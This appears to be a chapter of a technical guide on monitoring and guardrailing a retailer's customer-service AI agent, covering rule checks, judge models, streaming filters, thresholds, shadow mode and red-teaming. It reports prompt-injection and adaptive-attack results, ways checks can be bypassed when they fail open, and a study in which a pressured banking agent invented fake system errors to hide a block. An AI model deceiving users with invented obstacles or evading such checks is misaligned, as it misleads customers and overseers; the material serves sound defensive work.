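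The zeros count violations of the same rules that LeanGuard enforces, which makes them less impressive. The judge's figures are a more independent measure, and they fell by about a third to two-fifths. Some of the remaining flags were errors. For example, the judge flagged 18 activations of phone roaming that were allowed because the customer was abroad, which the system had recorded but the judge could not see. Others were real problems that no rule covered, such as handing a customer to a human agent too early.

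When stopped calls came with reasons, the overall fall in completed tasks was small enough to be due to chance, but retail completion fell more, by about eight points. One possible cause is a rule that allowed only one modification per order, which was stricter than the benchmark's policy and was involved in 158 of the stopped calls. A company that makes a rule slightly stricter as a precaution may end up with more unfinished tasks.

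Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard against deliberate attacks on a second benchmark, DTap. The success rate of attacks made directly by the user fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents had no permission to change records in most of these tests, and the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, task completion stayed at 75% and the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. None of the 289 attacks that still succeeded involved a call that changed a record. The harm was in the reply, such as a false statement about a bill, so checks on tool calls cannot replace checks on what the agent tells the customer.

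### Models that read the whole sequence

Checking some rules requires interpreting the conversation as well as looking at records. Suppose the retailer forbids its agent from pressuring customers into accepting store credit. No database field records pressure, and each message might look harmless on its own. A model that reads the conversation and the tool calls together is more likely to detect the violation.

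Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, describe a system that combines rules with a model's judgement. A language model first extracts rules from policy documents, splits or rewrites the vague ones, and groups them by the action they restrict. When the monitored agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent works as follows:

1. It fetches the rules for that kind of action.
2. It breaks each rule into yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user gave consent, and searches the session's history or asks a model to settle each one.
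3. It runs code that applies each rule to those facts.
4. It combines the results, giving more weight to rules that proved reliable in training, and returns a verdict with the broken rules and an explanation.

The weights stop one badly extracted rule from blocking everything, but they can also let through an action that breaks a rule. That makes the method less suitable for a hard limit such as the $200 rule.

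On the researchers' own benchmark of web agents, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the broken rules and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs. GPT-4o, given the whole policy in one prompt, identified only 31.5% of the broken rules. ShieldAgent took 31 to 34 seconds per run, while GPT-4o with the single prompt took 6 to 7. In a live test on a shopping site, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 46.8% to 65.3% with ShieldAgent, so about a third still broke a rule. ShieldAgent itself relied on GPT-4o, and a current model might well do better.

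AgentDoG takes a simpler approach, in which one fine-tuned model reads the full trace and the tool descriptions. It labels a run unsafe if any step was unsafe, and safe if the agent met a planted instruction and ignored it. It can also label where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. *AgentDoG* (2026), which introduced the first version, adds a method for tracing an action back to the steps or sentences that triggered it, which could save an investigator from reading the entire trace.

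*AgentDoG 1.5* reports recall and precision on ATBench, and the false-positive rates below are calculated from those figures. The combined version is a single model trained to give a verdict and diagnose the failure.

| Detector | Unsafe traces flagged | Safe traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B | 80.3% | 35% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B, combined version | 75.7% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 40% |
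| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0% | 18% |

All four detectors in the table far outperform chat guards, but they still make far too many errors to block refunds on their own. Llama Guard 3 caught 3.8% of the unsafe traces and Qwen3Guard 0.4%. Ordinary customer sessions should produce fewer false alarms than ATBench, because many of its safe traces contain a risk that the agent handled correctly. The detectors' diagnoses are also uneven, with the standard 4B model naming the right source of risk 75.2% of the time but the right type of failure only 27.5%.

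The developers also used AgentDoG 1.5 to check replies before users saw them. In 260 attempts to extract hidden prompts and other internal information, it cut unsafe replies from 109 to 70, while Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard stopped none. On another set of 35 attacks, Llama Guard 3 did about as well as AgentDoG 1.5, leaving 14 unsafe replies to AgentDoG's 15. In those attacks, the harm was in the text of the reply, such as private content, which a chat guard can check. AgentDoG 1.5 starts writing within a third of a second on average, but it writes several hundred tokens before its verdict is complete, so at the published speeds the customer would wait about 8 to 10 seconds. The retailer could avoid that delay by running the model afterward on every session that included a refund.

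### Departures from normal behaviour

In a third method, the retailer measures what the agent normally does and raises an alert when the numbers change sharply. This requires no description of the violation.

Suppose that between 2 and 3 p.m. on the last eight Tuesdays, the agent paid 10, 14, 12, 9, 13, 11, 15 and 12 refunds. The average is 12 and the standard deviation is 2. A common choice is to raise an alert when the count is more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means more than 12 + 3 × 2 = 18 refunds.

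That limit is too low, because eight weeks is a short record and this one happens to be unusually steady. If refunds arrive independently, the standard deviation of an hourly count is about the square root of its average, or 3.5 here. The limit then becomes 12 + 3 × 3.5 = 22.5, so the alert goes off at 23 refunds. If every hour of the week averaged 12 refunds, chance alone would cause about six false alarms a week at the lower limit and about one every two weeks at the higher one.

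One Tuesday, the agent pays 41 refunds in an hour, which sets off an alarm. An engineer checks the traces and finds that a software update has replaced every delivery date with the date of the order's last status change, so old orders look recent. Of the 41 refunds, 29 were for items delivered more than 30 days before the return request. The refund rule allowed them because it used the same wrong dates.

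Three weeks after a big sale, the agent pays 38 refunds in an hour, which sets off a false alarm. Every refund complies with the policy. More customers are returning things because the retailer sold far more than usual.

Dividing hourly refunds by the number of orders still within the return period would have separated the two cases. With 6,000 such orders, the usual 12 refunds an hour is 2.0 per 1,000 orders. After the sale there were 18,000, so 38 refunds was 2.1 per 1,000, which is normal. On the day of the faulty update there were 6,000, so 41 refunds was 6.8 per 1,000.

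Even a better baseline misses small, steady losses. One wrongful refund an hour raises the average only from 12 to 13, well below the limit, but at $60 each these refunds cost the retailer $1,440 a day. If the losses began before the retailer started measuring, the baseline already includes them. The retailer should also set a minimum as well as a maximum, because a sudden drop in refunds may mean that the agent is turning away customers with valid claims.

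### Matching the method to the breach

The three methods fail on different problems, as some of the retailer's possible breaches show.

| Breach | Exact rule | Model reading the trace | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund on day 41 | Stops it | May notice, if it has the dates and the policy | Misses it |
| Pressure to accept store credit | Has no record to check | May notice | Notices only if refunds fall sharply |
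| Wrong delivery dates in the order system | Allows the refunds | Probably misses it, since it reads the same dates | Raises an alert |

For refunds, the exact rule should come first. It gives the same answer every time, and staff can check the reason for a refusal against the order. The retailer's agent has only three tools, so writing rules for all of them is manageable. An agent that can run any program would be much harder to cover this way.

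Using a model to judge actions is worth the errors and delay when the company cannot write an exact rule, particularly if a person reviews the flags. Baselines need little computing power and can reveal problems nobody anticipated, but someone still has to find the cause. Once the engineer has traced the 41 refunds to the faulty update, the retailer can add an exact rule that refuses a refund when the order system's delivery date differs from the courier's.

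## Stopping or changing a response before the user sees it

When a check flags a reply or tool call, the simplest option is for the harness to refuse it, as the refund rule does, but the customer with the kettle still needs an answer.

### Six possible actions

| Action | What the harness does | Example at the retailer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Drops the reply or tool call | A refund on day 41 | The agent may try another route |
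| Redact | Removes or masks part of the text | Another customer's address in a reply | What remains may mislead |
| Regenerate | Has the model write a new reply | The 90-day promise | Takes another model call and may fail again |
| Fixed text | Shows a reply that staff wrote in advance | A reply that gives legal advice twice in a row | May not fit the question |
| Ask a person | Pauses until someone decides | A $250 refund | The customer waits |
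| Let through and log | Records the flag for later | A customer who swears about the kettle | Any harm has already happened |

The choice depends on how reliable the check is and whether anyone can undo the step. A draft reply is easy to replace before anyone has seen it, so a false alarm only delays it by a second or two. An email to a stranger can't be unsent, and recovering a wrongful refund is slow and unpleasant. The harness should block such a step if it breaks an exact rule, but a person should decide if a judge model only flags a possible problem. The harness can let a step through and log it when the step changes nothing, such as looking up the customer's own order, or when that kind of flag is often wrong.

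The retailer can also make some steps reversible. If the mail server waits five minutes before sending each order email, a slower check has time to cancel it.

If an agent's closing message contains an error, the harness should regenerate only that message. If it restarts the whole request, the agent may resend the confirmation email or try to pay a second refund. Two attempts are probably enough before the harness switches to a prewritten message.

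OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building software, describes three possible results for a tool call: run it, reject it with a message to the agent, or stop the whole run with an error. A related OpenAI library rejects a flagged call by default and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. That suits an honest mistake such as a late refund. The retailer should stop the run if it suspects an injection, because an agent following an attacker's instructions could use the rejection message to try something else.

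### Pausing for approval

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how an agent can wait for a person's decision. When the model requests a sensitive tool call, the software records an interruption instead of executing the call, and saves the state of the run. The deploying company's application shows the request to a reviewer. After the reviewer approves or rejects it, possibly hours later, the run continues from the saved state.

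If the agent proposes a $250 refund at noon and a manager approves it at three, another refund on the same order may have gone through in between, so the harness has to apply the refund rule again before it pays. The approval should cover only that order and amount. The manager needs to see the delivery date, earlier refunds and the customer's own words, because the agent's summary could repeat the error the review is meant to catch. Meanwhile, the agent should tell the customer that a person is looking at the request and when to expect an answer.

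### Replies that appear word by word

Chat products usually stream replies word by word, so a check on the finished text comes too late unless the harness holds the text back. The harness can hold the whole reply until it passes the check, release it in segments as each one passes, or show the text immediately and retract it if a check running in parallel flags it.

Suppose the kettle reply has 130 tokens, the model generates 100 tokens a second, and each check takes 0.13 seconds. Segments are 50 tokens long, and the model keeps generating while the checks run.

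| Method | First words appear | Full reply appears | What the customer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole reply | 1.43 s | 1.43 s | Only a reply that passed |
| Checked segments | 0.63 s | 1.43 s | The start of a reply that later fails |
| Parallel check | 0.01 s | 1.30 s | The entire bad reply, until retraction |

With segments, the customer starts seeing text 0.8 seconds sooner, but the full reply does not finish any earlier. The benefit grows with the length of the reply. A 3,000-token report would take 30 seconds to generate, and few people would wait that long for the first word.

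Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the documentation for a gateway add-on, explains that smaller segments allow quicker rejection but require more calls to the checking service. Guards and probes that score every token can react even sooner. A segment boundary can fall between "you have 90" and "days to return it", so the check should read each segment together with the text before it. Even then, a reply that begins "some shops allow 90 days" may look wrong until the next segment adds that this shop allows 30. The retailer's rule on accurate return periods therefore works best on a complete reply.

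Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, uses checked segments by default. Microsoft's *Content streaming* also describes the Asynchronous Filter, which sends text to the application immediately and checks it in parallel. If the filter finds a violation, the stream stops, and Microsoft guarantees that the violation signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At roughly four characters per token, the kettle reply is about 520 characters, so the customer could have all of it on screen before the signal arrives.

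The retailer's application is then responsible for removing the text. Azure sends the application character positions that show which part of the text a verdict covers and how much has been checked. Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and suggests the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools. Amazon's Bedrock has two similar modes. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that its asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information.

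A retraction removes words from the screen, but the customer may already have copied or acted on them. It also doesn't work for spoken replies. For short answers about money, the retailer should hold the whole reply until it has been checked.

Anthropic's API can stop a reply partway through. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers monitor the output of Claude 4 and later models as it streams, and when they intervene, the response ends with the stop reason "refusal". Refusals continue until the developer removes or rephrases the turn that caused the first one, or clears the conversation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat any partial output as incomplete and discard it.

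The developer can also have another Claude model take over automatically. If this happens partway through a streamed reply, the second model continues from the partial text, so the customer reads one answer written by two models. Anthropic says that when developers send the conversation back for the next turn, they should leave out any requests for their own tools that the first model made before the switch. A careful developer would run a tool call only after the response containing it had ended normally.

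These classifiers enforce Anthropic's policies, not the retailer's, but Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work sometimes triggers them, so they can still interrupt the retailer's agent by mistake. For example, a company that wants an audit trail could easily trigger one category by asking the model to copy its private reasoning into the reply or a tool call, which can cause a refusal. Anthropic recommends changing the prompt to ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind the answer instead.

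### A latency budget

The kettle request took 4.60 seconds without checks. The time budget below adds a guard model on the customer's message, an exact rule on each tool call, a judge model on the refund and a guard model on the reply. The guard and judge model delays come from the earlier comparison of 33 detectors, and the rule delay is an assumption.

| Check | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Customer's message | 0.190 |
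| Three exact rules, 0.005 each | 0.015 |
| Judge on the refund | 0.720 |
| Final reply | 0.130 |
| Total | 1.055 |

Running the checks one after another makes the request take 23% longer. If the harness runs the check on the customer's message during the first model call, which takes 0.90 seconds anyway, that check adds no delay, and the total added delay falls to 0.865 seconds.

The judge accounts for most of the remaining delay, so the harness should apply the exact rule first and skip the judge if the rule refuses the refund. The delay also depends on which model is used as the judge. In tests by Li and colleagues, GuardReasoner-8B, a guard that writes out its reasoning, took about 4.0 seconds per item. Using it as the refund judge would raise the total delay to about 4.3 seconds and nearly double the time the request takes.

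This budget also omits some checks. The guard on the final reply checks for abusive language and cannot verify the return period. A second judge could verify it while the guard runs, but if the judge took 0.72 seconds, the customer would wait 0.59 seconds longer. Checks on retrieved text and tool results would add further delay.

Running a check in parallel is dangerous if the harness doesn't wait for the result before it acts. In OpenAI's software, input checks run in parallel by default, and OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time a check flags the input. In the kettle trace, the harness reaches the refund 1.90 seconds after the request begins. If an input check that normally takes 0.19 seconds takes three seconds when traffic is heavy, the harness could issue the refund before the check flags the message.

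The harness therefore needs a gate that lets the model start working while the check runs but holds every tool call until the check passes. On a normal request the gate adds no delay, because the check finishes long before the model produces its first tool call. If the check fails, the retailer has wasted part of one model call.

Even with a gate, checking the customer's message does not replace checking the refund. OpenAI's input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and its output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect. Its built-in tool checks cover functions the developer defines, but not hosted tools or certain local ones, such as the tool that runs shell commands.

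### When a check doesn't answer

The budget uses average delays, but some checks will be much slower and others will never finish. If each of the three model-based checks misses its deadline 1% of the time, about 3% of requests will have at least one missing verdict. The harness can either refuse whatever it couldn't check (fail closed) or let it through (fail open).

Failing closed enforces the rule but interrupts the service. Suppose the guard for abusive language breaks down for ten minutes. The agent writes 500 replies in that time, and on average one reply in 10,000 is abusive. Failing closed would prevent an expected 0.05 abusive replies but leave 500 customers without an answer.

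By contrast, if the refund judge breaks down for an hour in which the agent proposes 12 refunds, staff can review all 12, and the customers get their money a little later. Failing open would be even less trouble on most days, but an attacker who learned that very long messages slow the check down could send one on purpose to bypass it.

Microsoft's *Content filtering* shows that a provider may have already made this choice. As of October 2024, if Azure OpenAI's filter was down or too slow, the request still completed without filtering. The response had the normal success code, and only an error message in one of its fields showed that the text had not been checked. A retailer whose software ignored that field would have thought the filter was working. OpenAI, by contrast, tells developers of cybersecurity agents to fail closed if a review times out.

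The retailer can choose separately for each check, and most of the sensible choices lie between the two extremes.

| Check with no verdict | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak check on the message | Answers questions, but sends refunds and emails to staff |
| Exact rule on a refund | Refuses the refund and alerts staff |
| Judge on a refund | Holds the refund for a person |
| Return period in the reply | Shows fixed text with a link to the policy |
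| Abusive language in the reply | Shows the reply and checks it again later |

Whenever the harness lets something through unchecked, it should record that in the trace so the content can be checked once the detector is working again.

### Refused customers and useless replies

A false alarm can leave a customer with no help. In April 2026, a GPT-5.4 deployment that had worked normally began to answer even "hi" with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request". He (2026) reported the problem in *GPT 5.4 in the deployment always responded with "I'm sorry"* and asked whether content filtering was the cause. The following month, Rota (2026) reported on Microsoft's support forum that Azure's content filter was blocking safe requests.

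Azure returns an error code when it blocks a prompt, but Anthropic returns a refusal with the same success code as a normal answer. A dashboard that tracks only error rates would not show Anthropic's refusals, so the retailer should count them separately.

The fixed text also has to match what the agent has already done. If the harness pays the $60 refund and then blocks the closing message because of the 90-day promise, "I can't help with that" would make the customer think the refund had failed. Instead, the harness can fill in a template from the trace, confirming that $60 is on its way and linking to the returns policy. If the agent has done nothing, the text should make that clear and offer a way to reach a person.

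### Agents that invent excuses

A blocked agent may also give a false reason for why it cannot help. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, a June 2026 JPMorgan study by Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, describes a test in which a user told a banking agent that its connection would "die" unless it handed over billing data. The agent replied with three messages that looked like Python errors, but the researchers say that no such errors had occurred. When the user offered a one-time password, the agent went back to normal.

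In a controlled experiment, GPT-4o played a bank's agent that was blocked from taking the step the customer needed, such as opening the billing page. A second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. Nine levels of instructions, L0 to L8, put growing pressure on the agent and gradually removed its honest options, such as admitting to being an AI or taking back an earlier claim. At L8, the customer also presented evidence against the agent's story. The table shows how often the agent invented an obstacle at the main levels.

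| Level | What the level added | Turns | Turns with an invented obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 to L3 | Threats and hints, but honest ways out remained | 360 | 0 |
| L4 | Alerts for rule violations | 60 | 0 |
| L5, four long sessions | No billing data, and no breaking character | 240 | 14 |
| L7, four long sessions | No taking back earlier claims | 240 | 71 |

Six of the eight long sessions (60 turns each) contained at least one invented obstacle. In those six, the first one appeared between turns 11 and 32. The zero at L4 slightly understates the problem, because the agent there had already blamed "audit restrictions" that were not in its prompt.

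At L5, the agent's prompt described only a screen that was still loading, but the agent told a customer that a hand-off between the customer record system and a billing module was delayed. At L7, the prompt contained fragments of error messages, and the agent completed one as "ERROR 502: Gateway Timeout" and presented it as something it had seen. When the customer at L8 produced evidence against such claims, the agent dropped the technical details and kept to one vaguer cover story, which was also unfounded.

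Rodríguez and colleagues also gave the agent the correct balance partway through. The agent used the figure when it had not yet invented anything, partly used it after one invented excuse, and ignored it in the four trials where it had already invented two or more excuses. Each of the six conditions had only one trial, so this is weak evidence that the behaviour becomes hard to reverse.

The study probably overstates how often this would happen to an ordinary retailer. It tested one older model, and few customers argue with a support agent for even 11 turns. Each level also appears to keep the instructions from earlier levels. If so, the agent's instructions at L5 already allowed plausible explanations and hinted at this kind of excuse, so its inventions were less spontaneous than the researchers suggest.

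Still, a company could create a milder version of the same conflict by accident. Suppose the retailer tells its agent always to be helpful, never to mention internal rules and never to send customers elsewhere. If a guardrail then blocks a refund, the agent can't answer honestly without breaking an instruction. If it falsely blames a payment outage, the customer may come back every day to try again.

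Rodríguez and colleagues suggest testing agents on such conflicts and training them to admit they are stuck, for example with "I cannot help with this right now and I'm not sure why". They caution that these admissions must not help an attacker work out the hidden rules. They also propose software that checks an agent's instructions for conflicts before the agent replies, and passes the case to a person or a safe default if it finds one. For detection, a second model could compare the agent's claims with the system's actual state, and a monitor could watch for technical excuses that become more detailed from turn to turn. They have not tested any of these ideas.

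The retailer could fairly easily compare a reply's claims with the system's state, because the trace already records whether each tool call succeeded. If a reply blames a system fault but no step in the trace failed, the harness can hold the reply.

The study also suggests a possible way to stop agents from inventing obstacles. At L5, agents in four of the bank's five divisions invented them, but the compliance officer did not. Its formal style let it tell customers, truthfully, that it was not authorised to comment. The retailer can give its agent a similar sentence, such as "I can't approve this refund, but I can pass it to a colleague", and make sure no other instruction forbids it.

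## Setting thresholds and testing the detectors before launch

A detector's threshold determines how many violations get through and how many customers the agent wrongly turns away. A vendor's default threshold is based on the vendor's own test data, so the retailer has to choose its own threshold using examples with known answers, then check that the guardrail works as part of the whole system.

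### Building a test set

Suppose one in every 1,000 messages at the retailer is a violation. A random sample of 3,000 messages would contain about three, far too few to measure recall. The retailer therefore needs a random sample of ordinary sessions to measure how often the detector raises false alarms, and a separate collection of violations to measure how many it catches. The violations can come from complaints, staff reports and examples that employees write. If the retailer instead finds them by searching old traffic with the detector it is testing, recall will look too high, because the violations that the detector misses will be missing from the collection.

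Before launch, the agent has no traffic of its own, but the retailer can start with transcripts from its human support staff and a pilot among employees. Two people should label the items, once they have shown that they apply the labelling rules in the same way. If a language model writes some of the examples, it should come from a different company than the detector, because a detector from the same company might recognise the writing style.

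The retailer should also add harmless messages that look like violations. A customer might quote a courier's insult, or ask whether to ignore an earlier email about a delay. These messages can be much harder to classify than ordinary traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that look for signs of prompt injection in agent traces, and one flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless traces but 38.7% of harmless traces designed to be difficult. The retailer should report false-positive rates for ordinary and difficult messages separately, because a combined rate depends on how many difficult messages the test set contains.

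Requests meant for the retailer's other agents also make difficult test cases. A request to book a meeting room is normal for an internal assistant but outside the job of a returns agent. Pal and colleagues produced 288 test cases at Uber by swapping requests between agents. They also wrote messages that combine a valid request with a forbidden one, and their guardrail blocked 92.2% of these. Its false-positive rate was 3.6% if blocking these mixed messages counted as correct and 17.1% if it counted as a mistake. The retailer needs to decide how to label such cases before it looks at any scores.

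### Keeping the final test separate

The retailer then splits the labelled items into two parts. It chooses the threshold on the first part, freezes it, and measures recall and false positives on the second. If someone then adjusts the threshold to improve those results, the retailer needs new test items.

Related conversations have to stay in the same part. If one person sent 40 versions of the same role-play, with 30 in the first part and 10 in the second, the detector may do well on the 10 only because the threshold already suits that person's wording. Pal and colleagues keep near-duplicates and variants from one attack campaign together and limit how many examples any one source can contribute.

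Even a clean split can give a misleading result if the two parts are too alike. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set thresholds for a text-similarity guardrail so that it flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models. On new request templates and document formats, the same thresholds flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. At the stricter setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions but 2.0% of harmless standalone questions. The retailer's second part should therefore include something new, such as the most recent month of traffic or a product line missing from the first part.

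### When violations are rare

A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate sounds accurate. Suppose it checks one million messages, of which 1,000 are violations.

- It flags 90% of the 1,000 violations, which is 900 true flags.
- It flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages, which is 9,990 false flags.
- Its precision is 900 / (900 + 9,990) = 8.3%.

About eleven out of twelve flags are wrong. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 9.1%, because it would not remove the false flags, which come from the far larger group of harmless messages. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave 999 false flags and raise precision to about 47%.

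On a test set that was half violations, the original detector would have had a precision of 98.9%. Published tests often use mixtures closer to that. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of agent-trace detectors, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test items. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a random attack higher than a random harmless trace 87.9% of the time. If 2% of sessions contained an attack, its precision would be 7.6%, though it could range from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on the mix of ordinary and difficult harmless traces.

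The retailer won't know its true violation rate before launch, so it should calculate precision at several possible rates. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8%, an estimate of the share of malicious queries in real chat traffic. The share in a shop's chat traffic is probably far lower. The table assumes 90% recall.

| Share of messages that are violations | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.1% false positives |
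|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 8% | 88.7% | 98.7% |

Checking fewer, riskier steps can also raise precision, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out. Suppose 20,000 of the million messages lead to a proposed refund, and 400 of those refunds would break policy. With the original 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate, a judge that checked only proposed refunds would raise 360 true flags and 196 false ones, a precision of 65%.

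### When sessions are long

False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless items and the errors are independent, 1 − 0.99^20 = 18.2% of harmless sessions with 20 checks will get at least one false flag. Even the kettle request, with its nine checks, would get one about 9% of the time.

To wrongly flag no more than 1% of 20-check sessions, each check could wrongly flag only about 0.05% of items if errors were independent. But they rarely are. A customer's dialect may trigger the detector five times in one conversation, which concentrates the false flags in fewer sessions. The retailer should therefore count flagged sessions directly and report short and long sessions separately.

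A detector needs a limit on false flags for sessions as well as for messages. The message-level rate shows whether the detector holds the right messages, while the session-level rate shows how many customers it disturbs. Alfano and colleagues set both limits because one false flag can interrupt an entire session. They first chose separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's assistance, so that each wrongly flagged the same share of harmless passages. They then moved both thresholds by the same amount until the share of harmless sessions with any flag met their target. *ConfGuard* (2026) gives a reason for this second step. For its monitor of industrial-maintenance agents, thresholds set on short windows of data missed the false-alarm target, but thresholds set on whole sequences met it.

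Missed violations also accumulate over a session. If the retailer wants to miss a violation in at most 5% of 20-step sessions, it can divide that target by 20 and allow a 0.25% miss rate at each step, which is safe but strict. Ray shows that setting the threshold on whole sessions can give the same guarantee without this division, provided that future sessions resemble the ones used for calibration.

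### How sure a result is

A detector that raises no false alarms in 3,000 harmless sessions could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of a clean result is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. When a test produces no false alarms, dividing three by the number of sessions gives an approximate upper limit on the rate. Alfano and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, which gives an upper limit of 0.12% for zero flags in 3,217 sessions. With 50,000 harmless sessions a month, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 50 wrongly flagged sessions.

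Recall is usually less certain because violations are harder to collect. If a detector catches 18 of 20 violations, its measured recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%. If it catches 180 of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%. These calculations treat sessions as independent, so 3,000 sessions from 300 regular customers provide less evidence than 3,000 from different people.

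A judge model may also give different verdicts on the same text, so Waibl and colleagues ran their content-moderation tests five times. Repeating a test shows how much the verdicts vary, but testing the same 20 violations five times doesn't show how the judge handles others.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose the agent writes 100,000 replies a month, and 200 of them promise the wrong return period. A miss costs the retailer $60 on average in refunds and staff time. After a false alarm, the customer gets a standard text with a link, which costs $0.50 on average because a few customers then contact staff. The total cost at each threshold is $60 times the number of misses plus $0.50 times the number of false alarms.

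| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Misses | False alarms | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 5% | 4 | 4,990 | $2,735 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 2% | 10 | 1,996 | $1,598 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0.5% | 20 | 499 | $1,450 |
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.1% | 60 | 100 | $3,650 |

With no detector, the 200 wrong promises would cost $12,000. The best of the four thresholds is 0.7. Lowering it to 0.5 would catch ten more wrong promises, saving $600, but the extra 1,497 false alarms would cost about $749.

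The best threshold depends on the estimates. It would be 0.3 if a miss cost $600, and 0.5 if 400 replies a month were wrong instead of 200. The retailer should try the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible values and see whether the best threshold changes. If it does, better estimates may be worth more than a better detector.

The measured table is a safer basis for the threshold than a calculation from the costs. By that calculation, the retailer should hold a reply when the chance of a violation exceeds 0.50 / (0.50 + 60), or 0.8%. But this works only if the score is a true probability, and guard models' scores usually aren't.

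Some harms, such as hateful replies, can't sensibly be given a price. For these, the retailer could instead set a minimum recall, such as 95%, and use the threshold that meets it with the fewest false alarms. Staff time may also limit the choice. If every flag goes to a person and the team can read 100 a day, a threshold that produces 300 a day won't work, even if it looks best in the table.

### Running without blocking

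The next step, called shadow mode, is to run the detectors on live traffic and record what they would have blocked, without blocking anything. This exposes false alarms that a test set missed.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an agent-system monitor that raised no false alarms in an offline test with only four harmless cases. On the first day of shadow running, one of its rules wrongly flagged a star-rating field as suspicious repetition. The field appeared in about ten content sources, so the error would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without raising a flag. This is good evidence about false alarms, but it doesn't measure recall.

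Comparing a new detector with an old one can also mislead. In *Owner-Harm* (2026), a new guardrail ran in shadow mode for over 11 days and agreed with the existing rules on 99.47% of 30,204 calls. Most calls were harmless, so high agreement was almost inevitable. The disagreements were more informative. They were 157 apparent violations that the old rules had passed and four harmless calls that the new guardrail would have blocked. However, the developer reviewed only a sample of the 157 and knew the guardrail's verdict on each. The retailer should ask someone other than the developer to review the disagreements between its detectors, without showing them which detector flagged each call.

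Missed violations are the hardest to find in shadow mode. In the earlier example of a million messages, the detector misses 100 violations among 989,110 unflagged messages, so a person who reads 1,000 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding at least one. Pal and colleagues give a stronger judge model the agent's rules and the conversation, but not the guardrail's decision. People then review the cases where the judge and guardrail disagree, along with a sample where they agree. This finds more misses, although it can still overlook violations that both models miss.

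Shadow mode can't show how the agent or the customer reacts to a refusal, since nobody receives one. The retailer should first switch blocking on for a small share of sessions, perhaps 5%, and keep each session entirely in or out of the trial. Pal and colleagues use the same frozen version of the policy in shadow mode and in the limited trial. If that version does badly, the previous one stays in force.

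### Red-team testing

In red-team testing, people or automated attackers try to make the system break its rules, with the company's permission and using accounts that can't harm real customers. The retailer should give these testers specific goals, such as getting a refund outside the return period or making the system email a customer's order to a stranger. Testers who didn't build the guardrail are more likely to try something its developers didn't consider.

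A fixed list of known attacks is useful for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, but it overstates protection. Developers may have trained or tuned the detector on those attacks, and a real attacker can see what gets refused and change approach. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences such as PIGuard that stopped most fixed attacks let through up to 50% of attacks that adapted to them, on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommends testing with attacks developed for the particular system.

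An attacker can also keep trying. If a detector catches 90% of attempts and its misses are independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one past it. The retailer should therefore record how many attempts and hours the first success took, as well as the overall success rate. It should also give the testers realistic feedback, including any refusal message a customer would see. After each fix, the testers should try new attacks, because repeating the old one tests only that fix.

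Red-teaming cannot prove that an attack is impossible. For the worst outcomes, the retailer should assume that someone will eventually fool the detector, and should test whether another safeguard, such as the exact rule on refunds, stops the harm.

### Testing the whole path

Whether a detector is right doesn't determine whether the system succeeds. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on simulated household robots and measured both whether the guardrail intervened and whether the harm occurred. Without a guardrail, 47.7% of attacks caused the intended harm. The RoboGuard guardrail failed to intervene in 82.1% of attacks, the worst result in the test, yet only 23.9% ended in harm. RoboSafe cut harm to 5.8% but blocked 91.0% of safe instructions, and the robot completed 11.3% of its safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without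 a guardrail.

The retailer can do the same for refunds by comparing the detector's verdict with the payment ledger, as in the coverage audit. The comparison has four possible results.

| Detector's verdict | Ledger | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | No payment | The guardrail worked |
| Flagged | Payment | The harness ignored the flag, or the refund took another route |
| Not flagged | No payment | Something else stopped the refund, such as the model or the refund service |
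| Not flagged | Payment | The detector missed the violation |

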